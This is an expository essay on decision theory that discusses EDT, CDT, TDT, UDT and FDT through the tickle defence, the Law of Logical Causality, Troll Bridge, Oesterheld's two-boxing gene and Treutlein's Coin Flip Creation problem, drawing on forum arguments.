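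Causal decision theorists had used the condition to defend CDT. Demski asked what happens to EDT if its followers also know what they are going to choose. Suppose an agent has settled on smoking and knows this, but acts at random 1% of the time. Refraining then has a small positive probability, so its EDT value is defined. But if she refrained, it would be because of a random slip, which has nothing to do with the lesion. Refraining would therefore give her no evidence beyond what her decision already gave her, so smoking is better under EDT, as it is under CDT.

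This is a much stronger tickle defence than Eells's original, because she doesn't have to know her desires or how she weighs reasons, as long as she knows what she will choose. It also partly answers the objection that such knowledge comes either too early or too late, since the random slips keep the EDT value of refraining defined. But she still needs a way to know her choice before she makes it. Demski suggests she might work it out from her own source code, learn it from experience, or use a decision rule that looks for choices consistent with such knowledge.

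The defence is a problem for anyone who liked EDT because it recommends one-boxing. If the predictor can't foresee the agent's random slips, an EDT agent who knows her own policy learns nothing more about the prediction from one-boxing, so she takes both boxes. For the same reason, she betrays a copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma if the copy's random slips are independent of hers. If the predictor can foresee the slips too, the act remains evidence about the prediction, and EDT and CDT still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, CDT recommends that the man toss a coin to decide whether to flee, as if Death might fail to predict the toss, whereas EDT gives him no reason to flee.

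### The Law of Logical Causality

Demski tried to remove these last disagreements by changing what a CDT agent counts as a cause. Under his "Law of Logical Causality", an agent who obeys ratifiability must treat an event as an effect of her act if learning that the event occurred would change the probability she gives to that act. A perfect predictor's prediction meets this condition, so a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem must treat the contents of the box as an effect of her choice, and she one-boxes. The man in Damascus must likewise treat Death's location as an effect of where he goes.

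The law does not affect the robots' utility functions. If a robot already knows its decision, learning its type gives it no new information about what it will do, so its type can still be a cause of the decision. The same is true of a lesion that affects how someone decides.

As Demski points out, a lesion that acts after the decision, like a trembling hand, is an exception. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and among those who decide to refrain, 10% of carriers smoke anyway, compared with 1% of others. If an agent who has decided to refrain learned that she had the lesion, she would become more confident that she will smoke. The law then requires her to treat the lesion as an effect of smoking. With the usual payoffs, smoking is worth −80.9 to her and refraining −47.6, so even a CDT agent refrains. This looks like a mistake, because whether she had the lesion was settled long before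 she chose. Ahmed's answer to van Fraassen, that her real option is to try to smoke, works better here.

Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem creates another problem for the law. An agent would benefit from crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses while the system of arithmetic it reasons with is inconsistent, meaning that the system can prove a contradiction. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is better. It reasons that if it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it crossed anyway, its system would be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, this reasoning is enough to prove that crossing does lead to an explosion. The agent therefore stays off a bridge that is safe if arithmetic is consistent, because it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

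In the second post, Demski had mentioned Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem as a possible reason to want CDT. If the consistency of arithmetic counts as a cause of the decision, a CDT agent holds the probability of consistency fixed and crosses. The third post's law seems to require the opposite. A commenter observed that in Eisenstat's probabilistic version, the agent's chance of crossing depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, so the law makes consistency an effect of crossing. Demski agreed that this seems to cause trouble for the law. He suspected that his argument for the law would turn out not to apply to Troll Bridge. If he was right, the law lacks support in one of the few examples that had made him want causal reasoning.

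### Later attempts to make the argument precise

Demski described the argument of the third post as far from watertight and badly in need of formalisation. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* supplies a theorem for a limited class of problems. He gives an EDT agent and a CDT agent the same network of causes and probabilities, and has each favour only the acts that come out best by its own calculation. He then makes three further assumptions:

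- Each act keeps at least some small probability.
- The agent knows the probabilities with which it will choose each act. This is the ratifiability condition.
- Those probabilities are the only direct cause of the act. Demski calls this implementability.

Under these assumptions, the same choices are consistent for EDT and CDT agents. Demski calls the proof a version of the tickle defence. The known probabilities screen the act off from any hidden cause of the choice, so the two theories assign the same values. Demski also gives a version for agents who know their own probabilities only approximately. The act can then provide a little evidence, but the difference between the EDT and CDT values approaches zero as self-knowledge improves.

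One commenter doubted that a self-aware EDT agent would reason this way. If she imagines acting differently, she should infer that she decided differently, and from that infer something about the decision's causes, which is ordinary EDT reasoning. Demski's conclusion follows only if she holds her decision fixed and attributes the different act to chance. Demski later acknowledged a similar complaint, that the implementability assumption might covertly introduce CDT's way of reasoning into EDT. An agent who knows her decision has a reason to hold it fixed, but an agent who is still deliberating may not know it.

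Demski himself became much less optimistic about the argument because of XOR blackmail. He had expected to be able to deny that there was any good account of causation in cases where EDT agents couldn't learn about causes by acting at random. But in XOR blackmail, which his framework can't represent, there seems to be a clear sense in which paying the blackmailer doesn't prevent the harm, even though an EDT agent couldn't learn this from the kind of random experiments he had in mind. He didn't know where that notion of causation came from, or whether to trust it.

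He returned to the theorem's assumptions in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), after sketching a way to remove one of them with a framework of Jessica Taylor's. He found implementability the hardest of the remaining assumptions to accept. A lesion that works like a trembling hand violates it, because something besides the agent's chosen probabilities then helps determine what she does. A predictor who can foresee her random choices also violates it, unless she counts the prediction as an effect of her act.

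## The two-boxing gene

Demski's robots differ in their utility functions but follow the same decision rule. In a 2015 forum post, *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar Oesterheld described a gene for two-boxing, a hidden cause that might act on the decision rule itself.

Omega, the forums' usual name for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, offers the player the standard two boxes after examining only her DNA. Researchers have found that most people who two-box in such problems have a certain gene, and that one-boxers don't have it. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player lacks the gene and leaves it empty if she has the gene. She doesn't know whether she has it.

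| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose that 90% of two-boxers have the gene. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the player should one-box. Under CDT, the chance that she has the gene is the same whatever she does, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

EDT recommends one-boxing whenever one-boxing raises the chance of finding the million by more than 0.001, whereas the smoking example needed a difference of 0.1. A tickle defence would therefore have to remove almost all of the correlation to make EDT recommend two-boxing.

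### The smoking lesion with money

In Oesterheld's causal diagram, one arrow runs from the gene to the player's choice and another from the gene, through Omega, to the opaque box. He then leaves Omega out, since it only makes the money depend on the gene, and gets the same diagram as for the smoking lesion.

Oesterheld compares the two-boxing gene problem to Yudkowsky's 2010 chewing-gum problem, in which a gene called CGTA inclines people to chew gum and also causes throat abscesses. *chocolate ice cream after all* quotes Yudkowsky calling chewing the dominant action, because it leaves people better off whether or not they have CGTA. Chewing gum corresponds to taking the extra $1,000, and the abscess to missing the million.

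Oesterheld presumed that most readers of the forum would one-box, although most of them also thought that people should smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The replies were more divided than he expected. Several commenters would two-box, one of them only if the simplified diagram was complete. Another would one-box and also refrain from smoking, because the two problems seemed identical. So the thread is poor evidence of a shared intuition. But anyone who would one-box in this problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem has to name a difference that the diagram doesn't show.

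Oesterheld suggests that people add an assumption to the medical stories. They imagine that CGTA produces a tickle, which someone who has read the study can notice and override. They don't consider that CGTA might influence what someone thinks about EDT and CDT, though nothing in the story rules this out. He deliberately leaves the workings of his own gene unspecified. It might make carriers comfortable with CDT, affect how they interpret studies of the gene, or convince them that they don't have it. The player knows only that carriers usually two-box.

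The last of these mechanisms is less of a problem for the tickle defence than it looks. If carriers typically feel sure that they lack the gene, and the player knows this, her confidence is a symptom she can take into account before she chooses. But if the gene makes her completely certain that she lacks it, no evidence can change her mind, and even EDT recommends two-boxing.

Oesterheld also denies that the player could learn which gene she has from a preliminary decision of the kind Eells relied on. The gene might still change her mind, so she finds out only when she makes her final choice. Johannes Treutlein, who later adapted the case into one about a coin flip, argues in *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) that an agent should use the evidence her act provides as long as she doesn't know what the common cause did to her.

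### Compulsion or reasoning

Much of the disagreement in the thread came from people imagining different genes. On one reading, the gene produces a compulsion. A commenter compared it to the photic sneeze reflex, which makes some people sneeze in bright light. In this version, Omega shines a light at the player, pays her $1,000 if she doesn't sneeze, and separately pays her $1,000,000 if she has the gene for the reflex. If she can hold back a sneeze, she should, and she should be delighted if it takes some effort, because that suggests she has the gene. If she can't hold it back, advice won't help her.

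That seems right, and it supports two-boxing when the gene works this way. The urge to sneeze is already good news, and you lose nothing by suppressing it.

On the other reading, the gene makes its carriers reason their way to two-boxing. One commenter argued that if Omega has analysed that reasoning and foreseen its conclusion, the case is the same as Newcomb's problem. A commenter called Unknowns made the point with deterministic AI programs that can't read their own source code. Omega reads the code and fills the opaque box for any program that will one-box. Suppose one program reasons that its code is already fixed, that acting like a one-boxer won't change it, and that it may as well take both boxes. Omega has foreseen this reasoning and left the opaque box empty.

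Unknowns equated looking for a gene with reading the code, but a gene normally determines far less of what someone will do than a program's complete source code does. One critic suggested that checking for the gene is more like Omega running a short test on the code that usually predicts its output. A player might have good reason to think that such a test wouldn't work on her. This critic would expect to be an exception if about 70% of people fitted the pattern, but at 99.9% would start to treat the gene as another name for the brain state that produces the decision. The strength of the correlation alone can't show that the gene is that brain state, however, because a nearly irresistible compulsion would also produce a 99.9% correlation.

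If the researchers' subjects chose on impulse and had never heard of the gene, their choices may be weak evidence about someone who has read the results and is working out what to do. A commenter argued that the study can serve as Omega's simulation only if the subjects had similar information and decided in a similar way. Oesterheld answered that the researchers could have told their subjects that such a study already existed. Another commenter asked whether the player should compare herself with all one-boxers or only with reluctant ones who were following EDT. Oesterheld stipulated that the correlation holds for reluctant one-boxers too.

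Several people objected that if a gene determines the player's choice, she isn't choosing, and advice is useless. This objection is fair if the gene overrides whatever she concludes, but poor if it works through her reasoning. One reply compared her to a chess computer, which plays badly if it stops looking ahead because its moves are already determined.

### Which gene does Omega read?

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, answered Oesterheld by asking how Omega picks the gene. An updateless agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what UDT recommends in this problem. Dai describes her as choosing between two ways mathematics might turn out, only one of which is logically consistent. In one, UDT agents one-box, and the genes correlated with two-boxing are genes for compulsions or for decision procedures unrelated to UDT. In the other, UDT agents two-box, so the genes that lead people to use UDT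 are also correlated with two-boxing.

Suppose Omega reads the most common gene correlated with two-boxing, in a population of 60 updateless agents who share one gene, 40 compulsive two-boxers who share another, and a few habitual one-boxers with neither. We include the one-boxers so that there is still a correlation if the other 100 agents all two-box.

| What UDT recommends | Gene that Omega reads | Each updateless agent gets | Each compulsive two-boxer gets |
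|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | The compulsive two-boxers' | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | The updateless agents' | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the updateless agents one-box, the only common gene among two-boxers belongs to the compulsive group, and Omega fills the box for everyone else. If they two-box, their own gene becomes the most common among two-boxers, by 60 to 40. UDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

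This depends on the updateless agents being the larger group. If there were 40 of them and 60 compulsive two-boxers, Omega would read the compulsive group's gene whatever UDT recommended. Each updateless agent would get $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,001,000 by two-boxing, so UDT would recommend two-boxing.

Under Dai's other rule, Omega picks a gene at random from all human genes and gives the million to people who lack that gene. The player happens to live in a world where the chosen gene is correlated with two-boxing. UDT agents' choices don't affect which gene Omega picks, so the same boxes contain the million whether they one-box or two-box. Two-boxing gets them $1,000 more, so UDT recommends it.

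Ordinary EDT can disagree with UDT under this second rule, because the player has learned that the gene Omega read is associated with two-boxing. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two genes, the updateless agents' and the compulsive two-boxers', and that Omega was equally likely to pick either. Suppose also that the player reasons exactly as the other 59 people with her gene do, so her choice reveals theirs. If she one-boxes, her gene is associated with one-boxing, so Omega must have read the other gene, and she gets $1,000,000. If she two-boxes, both genes are associated with two-boxing, so Omega could have read either, and her expected payoff is $501,000. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes.

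An updateless agent also counts the worlds where Omega reads her gene and she learns that it is associated with one-boxing. With those worlds included, a policy of one-boxing is worth $500,000 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $501,000. One-boxing only changes how the gene is described to her in the worlds where the box is empty, and doesn't make the box more likely to contain the million.

### Is the medical case different?

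Dai introduced the random rule to match the medical problem. In the chewing-gum story, the same gene affects both gum-chewing and abscesses by coincidence. No process identifies whichever gene gum-chewers have and then gives its carriers abscesses. Dai thinks that people who favour one-boxing in Oesterheld's case implicitly assume such a process, and that this is why they judge the two cases differently.

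Oesterheld objected that his problem specified that Omega reads the two-boxing gene, or the most common gene correlated with two-boxing. He doubted that the random version was Newcomb-like, since Omega would mostly be reading other genes. He also thought the medical case fitted his version, because the body always reads CGTA and turns it into abscesses, just as Omega always reads the two-boxing gene and turns it into money. He suggested that UDT agents could change whether their genes include CGTA by refusing gum.

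Oesterheld describes his problem correctly, but this last step doesn't follow. CGTA is a particular stretch of DNA. If its carriers all gave up gum, it would no longer be correlated with chewing, but they would still get abscesses. "The gene correlated with two-boxing" can refer to different stretches of DNA, depending on what people do. When Omega looks for whichever gene fits that description, the simplified diagram is missing an arrow from the study participants' choices to the gene that Omega reads.

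Omega might instead read a fixed stretch of DNA. It would then resemble a being in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that rewards people born with a particular gene, regardless of their choices. Nobody could earn the reward by one-boxing, and the case really would have the structure of the smoking lesion.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about contracts shows the difference. Before the study, someone offers one of the 60 agents a contract that binds her to one-box. If she follows CDT and expects the others to two-box, she declines, because 59 two-boxers would still have her gene, against 40 with the other, and Omega would read hers anyway. If the contract binds all 60, she signs, because it raises her payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. It needs to bind only 21 of them to have this effect. No contract would protect anyone from an abscess, however many people it bound.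 UDT treats the 60 choices as one choice because they all come from the same reasoning, so agents who follow it one-box without a contract.

### A gene for the theory itself

Oesterheld assumed that timeless decision theory (TDT), FDT's predecessor, would agree with CDT here, because nobody simulates the player. Under TDT, as under FDT, the agent considers what would happen if her own computation had different outputs, and a gene doesn't look like a copy of that computation.

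A commenter pointed out that it might be closely related to one. Suppose a gene leads people to use TDT. Anyone who notices she is using TDT then has good evidence that she carries the gene. But she can't yet tell whether it is the good gene or the bad one, because that depends on what TDT recommends, and she is still working that out.

| If TDT recommends | Its gene is | Opaque box | One-boxing would get | Two-boxing would get |
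|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | A one-boxing gene | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | The two-boxing gene | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose TDT recommends one-boxing. Then an agent who follows TDT has the good gene and the box is full, so she would do better to take both boxes, and TDT seems to recommend two-boxing. But if TDT recommends two-boxing, she has the bad gene and gets only $1,000.

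The commenter said this was to some extent an "evil decision problem", in which someone works out what a theory recommends and then arranges the hidden facts to make that act a bad one. But the commenter also noted that the other act comes with its own gene and its own hidden facts. Another commenter in the thread rejected the label because anyone who one-boxes gets the million, however she came to that choice.

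The circularity is less serious than it first appears. An agent who plans to one-box and treats the box as already full will, on reconsidering, prefer to take both boxes. An agent who plans to two-box has no such reason to switch, because two-boxing still beats one-boxing by $1,000 when the box is empty. Anyone who compares the payoffs within each row of the table will therefore settle on two-boxing, just as in Newcomb's problem. In Jeffrey's terms, two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, so the choice is consistent, though its outcome is poor.

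When a TDT agent imagines TDT recommending something else, she also has to change whatever depends on that recommendation, including what other TDT users did in the study and therefore which gene counts as the two-boxing gene. So instead of reasoning along the rows, she should compare the $1,000,000 she gets by one-boxing when the box is full with the $1,000 she gets by two-boxing when it is empty. The commenter therefore leaned towards one-boxing and described the agent as controlling whether the TDT gene is the two-boxing gene.

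### Does this bring TDT close to EDT?

Another commenter in the thread denied that the agent has any such control, arguing that her decision can logically influence whether she one-boxes but not whether she has a certain gene. That is correct about her DNA. But the earlier commenter claimed that TDT gives her control over the gene's classification, which does depend on what TDT users choose. This control is worth money only if Omega acts on the classification. If Omega reads a fixed stretch of DNA, or if some other gene is more common among two-boxers regardless, a TDT agent can change what people call her gene, but that won't put a million dollars in her box, so she should take both boxes.

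Another commenter derived a similar condition from TDT's diagrams, which include a node for the answer an abstract process gives and physical nodes that determine whether a person or a calculator follows that process. If Omega checks only the physical facts that determine whether someone uses TDT, it presumably also knows what TDT recommends, so the answer helps to determine what goes into the box and the agent should one-box. She should two-box if her answer doesn't sufficiently determine what Omega does.

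Oesterheld worried that this would make TDT indistinguishable from EDT. If a study of other people can count as a simulation of the agent, studies of smokers might count too, and TDT would then recommend not smoking. But the agent's similarity to the people in a study matters only if the outcome also depends on what those people chose. The lesion would cause cancer in the same people whatever they had chosen, even if they reasoned exactly as the agent does.

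The commenter who found the circularity agreed that TDT would be very similar to EDT whenever the evidence concerns the unknown output of the agent's own computation. Agents following either theory try to "join the winning team", but a TDT agent does so only if being on that team is the same as choosing a certain act.

An example from elsewhere in the thread shows where they still disagree. Every AI has a true-or-false constant called TMP3 in its source code, and Omega fills the box based only on whether it is true. Suppose TMP3 is true in half of all AIs, and that 90% of those one-box, compared with 10% of the others. For an EDT agent that can't inspect its code, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so it one-boxes. A TDT agent treats TMP3 as fixed, because the constant doesn't depend on its computation's output. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000,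 so it two-boxes.

The correlation needs an explanation, though, since an unused constant doesn't affect what an AI does. Perhaps the programmers who set TMP3 to true also tended to install a different decision theory. If that is the only connection, an AI that knows which theory it follows learns nothing more about TMP3 from its choice, and under EDT it should also take both boxes. EDT and TDT then differ only for an AI that, like one of Demski's robots, doesn't fully know how it decides.

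## A coin that decides which chooser is created

Oesterheld did not specify how his gene leads people to two-box, and Wei Dai's analysis showed how much depends on the answer. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Johannes Treutlein replaces the gene with a coin toss that determines which kind of chooser is created.

In the Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega offers you the usual two boxes and tells you that it created you after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega created someone who would one-box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega created someone who would two-box, and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega did this. It may have given you EDT or CDT, or just added one fixed rule to an otherwise ordinary, messy human brain.

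| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 (never happens) |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 (never happens) | $1,000 |

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, because only someone created after heads would one-box, and two-boxing is worth $1,000. Under CDT, the chance of heads is 50% whichever act the agent chooses, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under CDT however biased the coin is.

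EDT can recommend one-boxing even if Omega is imperfect. Suppose a share q of one-boxers find the million, and a share 1 − q of two-boxers find it. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), so EDT recommends one-boxing whenever q is above 0.5005.

Treutlein expects TDT to recommend two-boxing, since a coin isn't a decision procedure and doesn't copy one. He thinks a TDT agent's uncertainty about what her reasoning will conclude is uncertainty about logic, while her uncertainty about how the coin landed is uncertainty about the world, so imagining a different conclusion doesn't change the coin. She therefore gets the same figures as a CDT agent. Treutlein presents the problem as one that EDT gets right and that causal and logical decision theories all get wrong.

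### Adding a simulation

In a second version, Omega tosses the coin and creates the chooser as before, but then simulates her decision and puts in the million if the simulated chooser one-boxes. Treutlein expects UDT to recommend one-boxing here, since the money now depends on a copy of the agent's own reasoning. Yet the people created after heads still one-box and get the million, while those created after tails still two-box and get $1,000. Because the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both versions, he finds it odd that the best choice should change.

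The two versions differ in what would happen if someone departed from Omega's design. Suppose that, before Omega runs the simulation, a contract binds a person created after tails to one-box. In the first version she loses $1,000 by it, because the coin alone decides what goes into the box. In the second she gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Yudkowsky's test with contracts therefore gives different results for the two versions. But Omega's guarantee rules out such a contract, and Treutlein can fairly ask why advice should depend on it.

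### Three accounts of UDT

Treutlein says he is uncertain how UDT works, and the answers he discusses and receives conflict with one another. UDT still has no single accepted form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions in *Understanding Trust*.

One account of updateless decision theory (UDT), AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, draws decision problems as trees. At some points the player chooses the branch, and at others chance does. At a third kind of point, Omega picks the branch according to the player's strategy, even if she hasn't carried it out yet. A UDT agent judges each strategy by its expected utility over the whole tree.

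AlephNeil argues that the smoking lesion doesn't need a point of the third kind, even though lesion and act go together. A lesion that makes people smoke without changing what they value must have determined part of their source code. An updateless agent chooses her source code from scratch, so she "wipes the slate clean" of the lesion's effect. The lesion is then a matter of chance, and she smokes. If we treat the coin the same way, she two-boxes, for $501,000 instead of $500,000.

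One commenter who liked AlephNeil's summary thought that redrawing the lesion problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating". Treutlein objects more specifically that an agent rewrites her code only if something in her present code leads her to do so, and a physical cause can have determined that too. The rewriting may therefore be correlated with the coin. An updateless agent who ignores this and two-boxes must be someone whom Omega created after tails. The objection succeeds against the idea of a clean slate, because nobody in this story chooses her code from outside it, but it does not show that the two-boxer had a better option.

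A commenter on Treutlein's post, who had implemented UDT as logical formulas, gave the opposite answer. In this version, the agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I one-box, I will get $1,000,000" and picks the act with the best proven result. She can prove from the rules of the problem that one-boxers find the million and two-boxers don't, without first proving that the million is there or that she will one-box. If she cares only about herself, she one-boxes. If she cares equally about whoever Omega might create, she is indifferent, because Omega's coin has the same chance of producing a rich one-boxer whatever she decides.

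For a self-interested agent, the proof-based version reaches EDT's answer whenever the outcome follows with certainty from the act. If the lesion always caused both smoking and cancer, and nothing else caused either, she could prove that she won't get cancer if she refrains, so she would refrain. Treutlein asked whether anything similar was provable in the usual smoking lesion, where the correlation is imperfect. The commenter could give a clear answer only if someone restated the problem with Omega in it and specified whom the agent cared about. Treutlein said he meant his coin example to be such a restatement. He guessed that the smoking lesion, once made precise, is no longer an argument against EDT.

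Proofs about acts that the agent won't perform can mislead her. In logic, "if I one-box, then X" is true for any X if she doesn't one-box. A comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that we want an agent to find some of these statements, that others are garbage, and that the hard part is defining which are which. For someone created after tails, the promise of $1,000,000 for one-boxing is a statement of this kind. It follows from the rules of the problem, but a CDT supporter would deny that this makes it a good basis for choosing.

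Vladimir Nesov's account treats the agent as an abstract program that belongs to no particular world. The agent controls events in any world where something runs it or reasons about it correctly. Normally the problem description determines which events those are, and the agent only picks a strategy. Here its choice also affects which worlds it appears in. If the agent one-boxes, Omega can't use it after tails and creates a different chooser there. The agent is therefore choosing which of the two worlds to appear in, assuming that it can't randomise or that Omega punishes it for doing so.

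Nesov thinks the world with the million is a bit better to inhabit. The other world will contain a chooser with a different decision theory, possibly a crazier one, who may put money to worse use. To see how much this matters, let f be the value of a dollar held by the other chooser, relative to one held by the agent.

| Value of f | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the agent cares only about its own money) | $500,000 | $500 |
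| 0.9 | $500,450 | $450,500 |
| 1 (the agent doesn't mind who has the money) | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The total money in the two worlds is the same in every row. The choice determines only whether the agent or somebody else handles the million.

### Does this turn UDT into EDT?

Treutlein thought that, on this account, an updateless agent that didn't smoke might also be more likely to find itself in worlds where it lacked the gene. He applied the same idea to Nate Soares's example about gamma rays. He suggested that UDT would then be equivalent to updateless EDT, at least here and possibly always, which he would welcome because updateless EDT seems easier to make precise. Nesov replied only that he meant the choices of a program somebody has already written, rather than a programmer's choice between programs.

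For a self-interested agent and a fair coin, the two theories give the same advice. Under updateless EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. But another of Nesov's remarks shows that the theories are not equivalent. He says that if the agent learned the result of the coin toss before choosing, it should one-box after heads and two-box after tails. A program with that policy can appear in both worlds. Suppose the agent cares only about its own money and Omega is equally likely to use such a program after either result.

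| Policy | Worlds where the agent can appear | Nesov's total | Updateless EDT's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Heads | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Tails | $500 | $1,000 |
| Match the coin | Both | $500,500 | $500,500 |

On Nesov's account, the agent adds up its payoffs across worlds, weighting each by that world's probability, so matching the coin is best. Updateless EDT averages only over the worlds where the policy occurs, so always one-boxing looks far better, because following that policy would indicate that the coin had landed heads.

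Nesov's total and updateless EDT can also disagree when the agent learns nothing, if the coin is biased enough. With a 1 in 2,000 chance of heads, Nesov's total is $500 for one-boxing and $999.50 for two-boxing. Updateless EDT still values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. To remove the disagreement, Nesov's agent would have to divide each total by the probability that it exists under that policy, which is what conditioning on the policy does. Treutlein's equivalence therefore holds for his problem but needs an extra assumption to hold in general.

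If an agent cares about others, its choice under EDT can also depend on whether both results of the coin flip really happen. Suppose the coin is a quantum device and both results happen in different branches of the universe. Treutlein points out that an EDT agent who cares equally about everyone created is then indifferent, since half of them will be rich in any case. If only one result happens, the same agent one-boxes, because that would be good news about the person who exists. The commenter with the proof-based version thought that the number of real worlds shouldn't affect a UDT agent's choice, and Treutlein agreed. A UDT agent who cares equally about everyone created is indifferent in both cases.

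### Three teachers and six pupils

The most damaging reply in Treutlein's thread imagines three teachers who raise orphans, one teaching CDT, one EDT, and one the logical theories. Omega tosses its coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each teacher one heads child and one tails child. When the pupils face the boxes years later, both of the CDT teacher's pupils try to take both boxes, but one mysteriously takes only the opaque box and gets the million. Both of the EDT teacher's pupils try to one-box, but one takes both boxes and gets $1,000. In the third pair, too, one pupil gets the million and the other gets $1,000.

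Each teacher's pupils receive a total of $1,001,000. The commenter concludes that EDT deserves no credit for the rich pupils, because another pupil followed its advice just as obediently and ended up poor. Another commenter adds that people often decide one thing and do another, such as deciding to work and then wasting the afternoon.

In this story the coin overrides the pupils' decisions. Treutlein answers that the coin could instead act earlier, by influencing what the pupils find convincing. If it landed tails, the EDT teacher's pupil would hear the lessons but not be persuaded. He suggests, half-jokingly, that readers who still reject his argument may have learned that they live in the tails world.

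This removes the odd gap between decision and act, but it doesn't make EDT better advice. The six children receive $3,003,000 in total whatever anyone teaches them. Those who end up accepting EDT may all be rich, but only because Omega chose which children could be persuaded.

We can test the advice in a case where it can affect some people's choices. Suppose Omega creates 1,000 people but fixes the choices of only 900. The other 100 follow whichever theory they accept, and nobody knows which group she is in.

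| | Must one-box | Must two-box | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (box full) | 450 | 0 | 50 |
| Tails (box empty) | 0 | 450 | 50 |

If the free people one-box, 500 of the 550 one-boxers find the million and none of the two-boxers do. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth about $909,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If the free people two-box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $92,000. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, but each of the 100 people who can act on the advice would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Treutlein's original problem contains no such people, so EDT's recommendation doesn't change anyone's payoff there.

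Treutlein thought that a similar complaint could be made about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor made its prediction ten years ago and you have studied decision theory since. You would still feel free to choose, and would only find out afterwards that the predictor had allowed for your studies. The commenter who invented the teachers replied that it depends on what the predictor worked out:

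- If it foresaw your studies, your present reasoning is still linked to the prediction and you should one-box.
- If it worked out only what your younger self would have done in the standard problem, the link is broken and you should take both boxes.
- If it worked out what your younger self would have done in this delayed problem, you should one-box, because you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the one in the predictor's imagination.

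Treutlein accepted most of this and didn't think it contradicted his main points, but it does make his second version easier to understand. A simulation, unlike a coin, gives the chooser a reason to think that her present reasoning is also happening somewhere that affects the money.

### Agents who cannot be placed in the problem

Another commenter distrusts any problem that isn't compatible with every possible decision procedure. This one isn't, because Omega can't put Bob in the tails case if he always one-boxes.

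As it stands, this rule would exclude too much. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, someone who is sure to take only the large box never sees it empty if the predictor is perfect. Abram Demski, in *Coherent Care*, still considers that problem well defined and offers a test to explain why. He treats a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff and a history of what happened. The function can check what the procedure would do in various situations, but it can't read the procedure's code. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem gives that procedure match what then happens.

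The problem with transparent boxes can be posed to any decision procedure, because Omega predicts what the procedure would do and fills the box accordingly. The smoking lesion isn't calibrated for CDT, and Demski called it ill-posed in 2017 for much the same reason. A commenter on the essay has the opposite intuition, because an imperfect correlation leaves a smoker some room to resist her urge, while a perfect and honest predictor leaves no room for two-boxing.

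Coin Flip Creation fails Demski's test in a more basic way than the smoking lesion does. If we put Bob in and the coin lands tails, Omega makes somebody else and never asks Bob anything. The problem then has no result to return for Bob, and he did nothing to cause that, whereas in the transparent version his own policy determines whether the box is filled. The second version of the coin problem has the same defect, because the coin replaces the procedure before Omega runs its simulation.

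Demski thinks we can compare two procedures fairly on a problem that is calibrated for both. If Omega installs EDT after heads and CDT after tails, EDT's followers end up richer, but we learn very little from that comparison because followers of the two theories never face the same box. But Demski doesn't think a failure of calibration always excuses the procedure, and he contrasts testing a design with advising someone who is already in a situation.

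Treutlein can fall back on the second task. He admits that an outside observer would see only Omega forcing someone to take one box or two, but he says the chooser herself still has to decide, and the evidence her act provides can help her reach her goals. He replies to those who say Omega's creatures have no choice that physics settles everyone's choices. Even an agent that knew its own source code would have to treat its decision as uncertain while it compared its options.

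### The 2022 defence of two-boxing

*No, EDT did not get it right all along*, a forum post from March 2022, argues that neither version of Coin Flip Creation is a proper decision problem. Because the coin picks your decision procedure, the post argues, it makes no sense to ask which one you would like to run. That question does make sense in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have simulated your procedure. The post accepts that choices can be predetermined and does not object to Coin Flip Creation on that ground.

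It also defends FDT for anyone who insists on an answer. If the coin lands heads, Omega changes the agent into a one-boxer, so there is no FDT agent to assess. If it lands tails, the agent may run FDT, and two-boxing gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. She gets so little because of a coin toss that happened before she existed. A commenter on Treutlein's original post had made a similar point, that switching to EDT wouldn't have helped her because Omega would have made her a two-boxer anyway.

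These two arguments are hard to combine, because FDT can't be credited with giving the right answer if there isn't one. The second argument also assumes that FDT recommends two-boxing before it places FDT agents in the tails case. In the second version, FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing because of the simulation, and Omega could then use FDT only after heads. But the central point still holds: a theory isn't mistaken just because its followers were unlucky in a coin toss they couldn't affect.

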